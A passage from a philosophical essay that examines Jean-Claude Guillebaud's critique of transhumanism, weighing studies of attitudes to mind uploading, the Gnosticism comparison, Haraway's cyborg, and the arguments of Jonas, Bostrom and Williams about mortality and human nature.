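Guillebaud mentions the theory in 2017 but does not argue against it. He says that anyone who takes the brain for a mere tangle of neural circuits can imagine uploading it, and calls this madness. Following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, he traces the project to ten meetings in New York and Princeton between 1946 and 1953, where researchers hoped to build a purely physical science of the mind. He says they wanted to "mechanise" human beings because they saw human fragility as the source of our troubles. Even if he is right about their motives, these do not explain why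 anybody holds the theory today or show whether it is true.

His two complaints are also hard to reconcile. He objects that transhumanists reduce the soul to connections between neurons, which is a materialist view, but ends the article by comparing their hope of immortality to a "neo-spiritualism" that still sets soul against body. Besnier called this a paradox, since transhumanists want to escape from matter yet leave out inner life and describe the human being as a mechanism. Guillebaud could say that the "pattern" has replaced the soul as the part that survives the body. That is a clever point about the people who expect to survive as software, but it doesn't show that they are ashamed of the body.

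Mind uploading is still very remote. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a group of American laboratories, published a wiring map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain is more than a million times larger, and even a complete wiring map of one would not be a working mind.

### Who is disgusted by uploading

In four studies with 952 participants in all, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who valued purity and were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn the scientist in the story. In the pilot study, 268 Americans first filled in questionnaires on their moral views and on disgust, including a standard scale with questions about situations like overhearing strangers having sex. The result did not depend on whether the mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, or on whether the scientist's body died.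 People who were prudish in the everyday sense therefore tended to side with Guillebaud, although one would expect them to find uploading attractive if the wish to upload came from prudishness.

People who were anxious about death, and those who condemned suicide, were more accepting of uploading. This fits the simpler explanation that people are drawn to uploading because they want to survive. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* likewise describes uploading as a possible secular afterlife that may clash with common intuitions about souls.

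These studies don't refute Guillebaud. Most of the volunteers were presumably not transhumanists, and people can approve of a fictional scientist without wanting to join him. Psychologists also use "purity" loosely. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reports that 86.7 percent of the articles reviewed connected it with whatever causes disgust. As a possible explanation for the link with sex, the Helsinki researchers suggested that digital minds could multiply by division, like amoebas, which would make sexuality obsolete, according to *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018). Guillebaud might have welcomed this explanation, since it would mean that people who recoil from uploading are defending sex. But Laakasuo later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeatedly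 replicated the result and still could not explain it.

### An ancient hatred?

Some critics trace the transhumanists' supposed hatred of the body back to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements, many of which held that the material world is a prison and that knowledge frees the spirit from it. Guillebaud does not use the word "Gnosticism" in the 2011 extracts, the 2014 debate, the 2017 article or the book's headings, though he may use it in the chapters themselves. The nearest he comes in the 2017 article is to contrast the Christian respect for the body with Plato, who he says defined the body as the "tomb of the soul". This is slightly inaccurate, because in the dialogues Plato has Socrates report the phrase as something other people say.

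Besnier openly compares transhumanists to the Gnostics, whose refusal of the world extended to hatred of the body. He argues that this refusal may have returned in the ambition to end human finitude, the condition of being limited and mortal. In his account, the Gnostic sects thought that a clumsy or malevolent creator had botched the world, and they hoped that knowledge would prepare the way for a good god to remake it. Transhumanists also see parts of human life as botched, which for Besnier include birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death. He says that removing all five would remove the human being. He also thinks that both groups want a rupture with nature, whereas Enlightenment thinkers wanted progress within it. He offers all this as a hypothesis that deserves more work.

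In *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?* (2019), the theologian and philosopher Stanislas Deprez observes that transhumanists rarely call themselves Gnostics and that critics who call them Gnostics rarely explain why. He takes his definition of gnosis from Hans Jonas, the German philosopher who wrote a classic study of the ancient Gnostic movements, and uses it to examine two transhumanist ideas that sound Gnostic, the rejection of the body and the singularity. He concludes that transhumanism resembles a religion but is difficult to regard as a form of gnosis.

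The difficulty is clear in Jonas's account of the Gnostics, who believed that the true God had nothing to do with this world and that the human spirit was a stranger in it, a spark that had fallen from elsewhere and needed to find its way home. Transhumanists typically don't believe in another world. They think that the mind came from matter and will always need matter to run on, and that better engineering is the way to fix matter's defects. An ancient Gnostic would probably have thought an uploaded mind was still imprisoned in matter.

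Deprez suggests "neo-Joachimism" as an alternative, after Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot who taught that history has three ages and that the last, an age of the Spirit, was coming on earth. The label seems closer to Kurzweil, who also expects a new age within history. That comparison would weaken Guillebaud's argument, because people can look forward to a new age without hating their bodies. Deprez is not trying to flatter the movement, either. In his 2018 review, he criticised Hottois for denying that transhumanism is a utopia, and asked how Kurzweil's promise of an immortal "human 2.0" by 2045 differs from religious prophecy.

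Writers still call transhumanism Gnostic despite his objections. Rodrigues (2019), in *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme*, quotes a list of Gnostic traits that includes rejection of the present world, the superiority of spirit and salvation through knowledge, but adds that the comparison is controversial. Płoszczyniec (2025), in *Oświeceniowe inspiracje gnozy transhumanistycznej*, treats transhumanism as a gnosis, which he defines, without mentioning the body, as belief in an exclusive knowledge through which people save themselves. He also uses the label to emphasize what transhumanism owes to the Enlightenment, while Besnier uses it to deny that transhumanists are the Enlightenment's heirs. Because the comparison can serve both purposes, it is weak evidence about whether transhumanists hate the body.

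### The body as a text

Guillebaud brings a similar suspicion to gender studies in his third chapter, whose headings also mention the Inuit of Canada and "French Theory", the American name for thinkers such as Foucault and Derrida. His reasoning can only be inferred from these headings, but the complaint that scholars have turned the body into a "text" is familiar. According to this complaint, treating the body as a product of language and social norms leaves out the physical body that gets hungry, pregnant and old.

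The complaint has some support from inside feminism. In *Au cœur à corps avec le Manifeste Cyborg de Donna Haraway*, the gender historian Gardey (2009) describes a paradox in the research of the 1970s. Feminists had put the body at the centre of their politics by demanding contraception and abortion. Yet Gardey says that scholars erased the body even as they studied it, because they had to forget it as a biological object to develop Simone de Beauvoir's claim that one is not born a woman but becomes one.

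Haraway's cyborg is a poor example of this erasure. Haraway (2007), in *Manifeste cyborg et autres essais*, the French edition of her essays, calls the cyborg a condensed image of both imagination and material reality. She wanted to undo the division of the world into pairs such as nature and culture, or living thing and artefact. The split between mind and matter is another such pair, and anyone who wants to save the mind and throw away the body needs it. Gardey insists that living flesh and blood remain in Haraway's machines, and contrasts her permeable, hybrid cyborg with the invulnerable one of male fantasies about artificial intelligence. But Gardey admits that this new kind of body is paradoxical, material and immaterial at once, so Guillebaud had reason to call the cyborg a "double figure".

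Haraway even shared Guillebaud's main political worry. She wrote "A Cyborg Manifesto" in the Reagan years, against a high-tech capitalism closely tied to the military, and later described biotechnology in the service of big capital as a force that remakes the inhabitants of the earth. She chose to work from inside that world because she did not believe in a pure nature that anyone could return to.

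When Besnier grouped thinkers of this kind with the transhumanists in his 2023 lecture, the journalist Ariel Kyrou objected from the audience. Kyrou said Haraway and the ecological thinkers close to her respect limits and return to the body and to matter, including animals, plants and minerals, while transhumanists want to abolish limits and merge only with their own machines. Besnier agreed about the body, but maintained that both groups want to be done with the human being as we have known it. Herbrechter (2025) makes a distinction similar to Kyrou's in *Ouverture*. He warns readers not to confuse the transhumanist wish to make humans nearly immortal with his own critical posthumanism, which is concerned with how ethics and politics could stop putting humans at the centre.

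Guillebaud's real disagreement with Haraway is about boundaries. He wants to keep the lines that separate humans from animals and machines because he thinks they protect people from domination. She associates policing those lines with a long history of male, racist and capitalist domination. Either could be right, but neither position involves shame about the body. Puig de la Bella Casa, in *Utopies sans innocence*, places Haraway in a feminism that distrusts claims to purity, which makes the charge of prudishness especially implausible in her case.

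## The defence of mortal, embodied life

Guillebaud's reasons for valuing mortal life do not depend on transhumanists being ashamed of having a body. He gives them most fully in his 2017 article for *Relations*, where he argues that death defines the human condition and is not a regrettable flaw in it. In his view, we belong to the human species because we are mortal and, unlike animals, know it.

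Guillebaud's example is the Greek gods, who feast with humans, sleep with them and share their rages. Because the gods never die, they don't need heirs. He thinks they come to share briefly in the "human order", in which each generation gives way to the next, but remain pathetically foreign to it.

Guillebaud then turns to Hans Jonas, the historian of Gnosticism who later wrote an influential book on ethics and technology, *Le Principe responsabilité* in French. Jonas called procreation life's answer to death. If we abolished death, he argued, we would have to abolish births as well, and the world would contain only old people who were already known, without the surprise that new people bring. Guillebaud concludes that immortality would end humanity rather than perfect it.

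He calls this an "innocent crime", a phrase he takes from Pierre Legendre, the jurist who also warned of a "post-Hitlerian" society. Guillebaud gives no source for the phrase and doesn't explain "innocent". Presumably he means that the people committing the crime mean well. The victim is harder to identify. If everyone now alive stopped dying, nobody would have killed anyone, and people who never come into existence can't complain. The victim would have to be humanity itself, as a kind of being whose life has a certain shape, so the charge depends on whether death really gives it that shape.

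### Does death make us human?

A trait can define a way of life without being good. For most of history a large share of people died in childhood, and a writer in 1700 could reasonably have called the grief of losing a child part of the human condition. Vaccines and clean water have made that grief much rarer, and nobody thinks parents are less human as a result.

The definition also seems wrong. A two-year-old is human but has no idea that she will die. A man who had stopped ageing would still pass Guillebaud's test, because he would know that he could die in a fall. He would fail it only if he could not die at all.

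The Greeks support Guillebaud less than he supposes. He says Jonas recovered their warnings, but in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a talk that contains the same passage on death and birth, Jonas remarks that people had lamented mortality, submitted to it or dreamed of exceptions, and "almost never" affirmed it. The talk opens with a chorus from Sophocles in which death is the one thing against which man calls for help in vain. Guillebaud could have used a better example from Homer, where Odysseus turns down a goddess's offer of immortality and goes home to his wife. But Homer also has the dead Achilles say he would rather be a poor man's labourer on earth than king of all the dead.

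Guillebaud still needs a reason to think that mortality is good for us. In *Le corps obsolète ?*, which opens the dossier on transhumanism in the same issue of *Relations*, Ravet (2017) argues that without fragility, suffering and the experience of death, we would lose beauty, tenderness, sharing and solidarity. This is partly true, since nobody can comfort a person who cannot be hurt. But people who no longer aged could still be hurt in many other ways, and we don't treat the kindness that sick people receive as a reason to preserve diseases.

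### Would births have to stop?

The Greek gods are a bad example for another reason: they have children with each other as well as with mortals, and they suffer for it. Cronus swallowed his children because he feared that one of them would overthrow him, and Zeus eventually did. It seems that immortals can have children, but the older ones may not want to give up their place to them.

Jonas's link between death and birth is a matter of degree. If a population stays the same size, the number of births a year equals the number of people divided by the average lifespan. Eight billion people living 80 years each would have 100 million births a year. That would fall to 50 million if they lived 160 years, and to 8 million if they lived 1,000 years. Births would stop completely only if nobody ever died and the population could not grow.

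Jonas introduced the abolition of death as an extreme that nobody would ever reach, a qualification that Guillebaud leaves out. His more careful claim was that longer lives must mean "a proportional slowing of replacement" and therefore a smaller share of young people. This is a serious worry. If people lived for 1,000 years, a town of 5,000 would have five births a year, and only about 2 percent of its inhabitants would be under twenty, compared with a quarter if they lived for 80. Jonas asked how right it would be for the old to take the place of the young.

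The fewer years are added to life, the weaker this worry becomes. If people lived to 100 instead of 80, a stable population would have a fifth fewer births. French life expectancy has risen from under 30 in the mid-eighteenth century to over 80 today, at first mainly because fewer children died. French families have also become much smaller, yet few people would want to reverse these changes. Guillebaud's argument is therefore strong against immortality but very weak against a few more decades of life, though he treats rejuvenation, too, as a way of giving up the human condition.

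Jonas's best point is that no amount of experience can replace "seeing the world for the first time", and that mankind may need a constant supply of newcomers to save it from boredom and routine. A transhumanist could reply that a younger brain would make an old person more curious, but a man who had lived 900 years still couldn't see the world for the first time. It is less clear that the fresh view newcomers bring is a reason for anyone in particular to die, and no doctor would accept it as a reason to withhold antibiotics from a woman of ninety.

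Guillebaud wrote a book about domination, yet his article surprisingly leaves out the most obvious political argument for death, that it removes people from power. A dictator who never aged could rule for centuries. This argument does not depend on a definition of the human being, and it would apply even to treatments that fell well short of immortality.

He could also have borrowed a distinction from Jonas's later work. In *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*, the Portuguese translation of a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in 1991, Jonas (2009) describes mortality as a burden because we can die at any moment, and a blessing because we must die eventually. Someone who thinks this can welcome vaccines and seat belts but doubt the value of a cure for ageing. On this view, people who never aged but could still die in accidents would keep the burden and lose the blessing.

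Jonas admitted to a "noticeable bias" but said he was offering neither a prediction nor a judgement of value. He argued that earlier ethics took mortality for granted and so could give no guidance on how long a life ought to be. He left that question open, whereas Guillebaud took a position on it.

### The dragon

The best-known reply to arguments like Guillebaud's is a fairy tale by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the World Transhumanist Association. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002), a dragon eats ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. No weapon can hurt it, so the king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and learned people explain that the dragon has its place in the natural order.

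When engineers finally propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality objects. He says that finitude is a blessing for everyone, "whether he knows it or not", and that being eaten is the noble fulfilment of human nature. Then a small boy says he wants his granny back. The missile takes twelve years to build, and when the dragon is dead the king asks why they started so late.

Bostrom argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to kill the dragon, that ageing is like the dragon in every way that matters morally, and that we therefore have compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. He wants more years of health, and thinks that more years of infirmity would be pointless. He estimates that about seventy people die for every minute of delay, which matches the dragon's toll of a hundred thousand a day.

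Bostrom took the adviser's phrases, mostly verbatim, from contemporary writers, and he cites the American bioethicist Leon Kass, so the adviser is not a straw man. Guillebaud would recognise the speech too. If the dragon had always been there, a philosopher could have said that it defined the human condition, with as good a case as Guillebaud has for death, but that would still have been no reason to spare the dragon.

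The comparison also fails because a dragon is an outside threat that people can kill without altering themselves, while ageing is part of how bodies work. Societies have also arranged inheritance, careers and families around ageing. Bostrom partly admits this at the end. The people in his story face a "frightening void" and perhaps overpopulation. He suggests that they might have children later and less often, use more efficient technology or settle in space, but he leaves the question open.

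Bostrom accepts that long lives may mean fewer births, as Jonas said, and thinks the exchange worthwhile. He may be right, but the fable doesn't help anyone to judge. Jonas wrote in 1972 that "the non-existent has no lobby", and the fable relies on a boy's grief for his grandmother, which nobody can feel for children who never existed.

### Three hundred years at forty-two

Guillebaud would have found a secular ally in the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote an essay in 1973 on a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, born Elina Makropulos, has drunk an elixir that has kept her at forty-two for three hundred years. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

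Williams thought that any endless life would go this way. If her character stays the same, everything that could matter to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her. If it changes enough for her to find new things interesting, the woman who enjoys the next thousand years will have so little in common with her that she has no particular reason to look forward to them. This argument is about what is good for the person living the life, which Guillebaud's argument from finitude barely addresses.

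It is also narrower than it looks. Williams thought death was usually a misfortune for anyone who still had projects that gave her a reason to go on living, including a woman of ninety with a half-finished book.

Philosophers have attacked even the narrow claim. Gorman defends what he takes to be the best version of Williams's argument, but finds it proves only that, although a few people with unusual minds might enjoy living for ever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, observes that most philosophers writing since Williams have thought an immortal life would not be a human life. This is also Guillebaud's view, but Tsuruta rejects it and concludes that immortal life can be desirable.

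Gorman's bet is frightening only if the player can never stop playing. Elina grew bored with a life without ageing, but she was able to end it, and did. Her story is a good argument against a life that nobody could end, but few transhumanists promise one.

### The flesh of the world

"La vie vivante" ends with religion. Its last chapter is titled "The flesh of the world", a phrase that French readers associate with the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that the body belongs among the things it sees and touches. In the headings on religious prudishness, Guillebaud implies that India, Islam and Christianity were each once more accepting of the body.

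He follows this with an attack on "insipid Christianity" and a heading on "the bitter taste of life". The image probably comes from the Gospel's salt that has lost its taste. If so, he is complaining that Christians have made their faith bland by avoiding the flesh, including its pain.

The "scandal" of the incarnation comes last. The word comes from the Greek for a stumbling block, which Paul used to describe the crucifixion. Many people in the ancient world found it absurd that a god should digest food and bleed to death, and some Christians agreed. Marcion, a second-century teacher, held that Christ had only seemed to have a body. Tertullian replied that Christ loved human beings along with the mess of their birth. Guillebaud's quarrel with the prudes therefore continues a dispute that began among early Christians.

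In 2017 Guillebaud called Christianity's attachment to the incarnation "original" and linked it to the beauty and dignity of the body. But contempt for the body has early Christian roots too. Paul preferred celibacy to marriage, and the first monks starved themselves in the desert. Guillebaud has theological reasons for regarding the incarnation as the real Christianity and the prudishness as a lapse. A transhumanist who loves the body could ask him to make the same distinction for transhumanism, and say that the people who call the body meat have betrayed the movement.

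Guillebaud also said in 2017 that everything in the transhumanist vision directly conflicts with Christian tradition. But he had mentioned an exception in the 2011 extracts, when he compared Kurzweil to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard favoured improving human beings, possibly until a "superior human species" appeared, and thought that this would help God. He was a priest when he developed these ideas, although, as Guillebaud notes, they angered the Vatican.

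A reader without faith can accept much of this. One can think that a person is a body, and doesn't merely use one, without believing that God became flesh. *La Vie* itself used "incarnation" more loosely when it introduced the extracts with a call for "a new form of incarnation". Guillebaud ends the 2017 article by asking whether we should learn to love life fully instead of fleeing our humanity in search of immortality. But an unbeliever may well answer that he wants to live another fifty years because he already loves life and his body.

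Praising death is easier for people who expect something after it. In Bostrom's fable, spiritual men comfort the dragon's future victims with the promise of another life, free from dragons. Christians hope for eternal life, and Paul calls death the last enemy that God will destroy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that death defines us, because the saints in heaven would then no longer be human.

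Christians usually reply that they hope for the resurrection of the body. In Luke's Gospel the risen Jesus shows his hands and feet and eats a piece of fish. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Christians want to escape from the flesh, and it clearly separates their hope from mind uploading. But it doesn't show that mortality is good. In Luke, Jesus also says that the risen will not marry, because they can no longer die. This closely resembles the world Jonas described, in which abolishing death also puts an end to births.

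Guillebaud could answer that eternal life is a gift, that people reach it by dying, and that it is not simply more of the life we have now. Many Christians would agree. But then he would have to object to technological immortality because of its source or the kind of life it offers, and give up the argument that an immortal being cannot be human.

### The debt to earlier generations

Guillebaud (2018) tried another approach in a column in *La Vie* on 8 March. He writes that he had read Legendre closely in the 2000s and now found him clairvoyant, even prophetic. Legendre thought that law and institutions make us human by handing down shared fictions, much as parents hand down a language. He especially stressed the "genealogical principle", roughly the rule that each of us comes from other people and has a recognised place in a line of descent. He believed that the West had let this inheritance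 decay into "generalised management", in which people no longer ask what keeps them human.

Guillebaud calls this a "technocratic delirium". He says the new technologies, especially genetic manipulation, are meant to make man his own master and creator, and to erase his debt to tradition and to the humanity that earlier generations taught him.

In 2018 he says that something we learn from others makes us human, whereas six months earlier, in 2017, he had said it was death. By the later account, a woman of two hundred who had learned to talk from her parents would easily count as human. The two accounts are connected, since people who are going to die have to teach their successors what they know, but grandparents who lived longer would have more time to do so.

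"Self-creation" is also an odd description of genetic engineering, because parents would choose the child's genes. The child would therefore owe the previous generation more than other children do, perhaps uncomfortably more. Jonas raised the better objection in 1972, when he asked what right anyone has to experiment on future human beings.

The phrase fits adults who redesign themselves, but even they did not invent the ideal of self-creation. Guillebaud traces it in the 2011 extracts to Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, the Italian Renaissance philosopher who declared that man may be whatever he chooses to be. The ideal therefore belongs to the tradition that Guillebaud accuses transhumanists of forgetting.

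France was preparing to revise its bioethics laws when he wrote the column. He hoped people would remember Legendre's warnings, but did not say what the new law should forbid.
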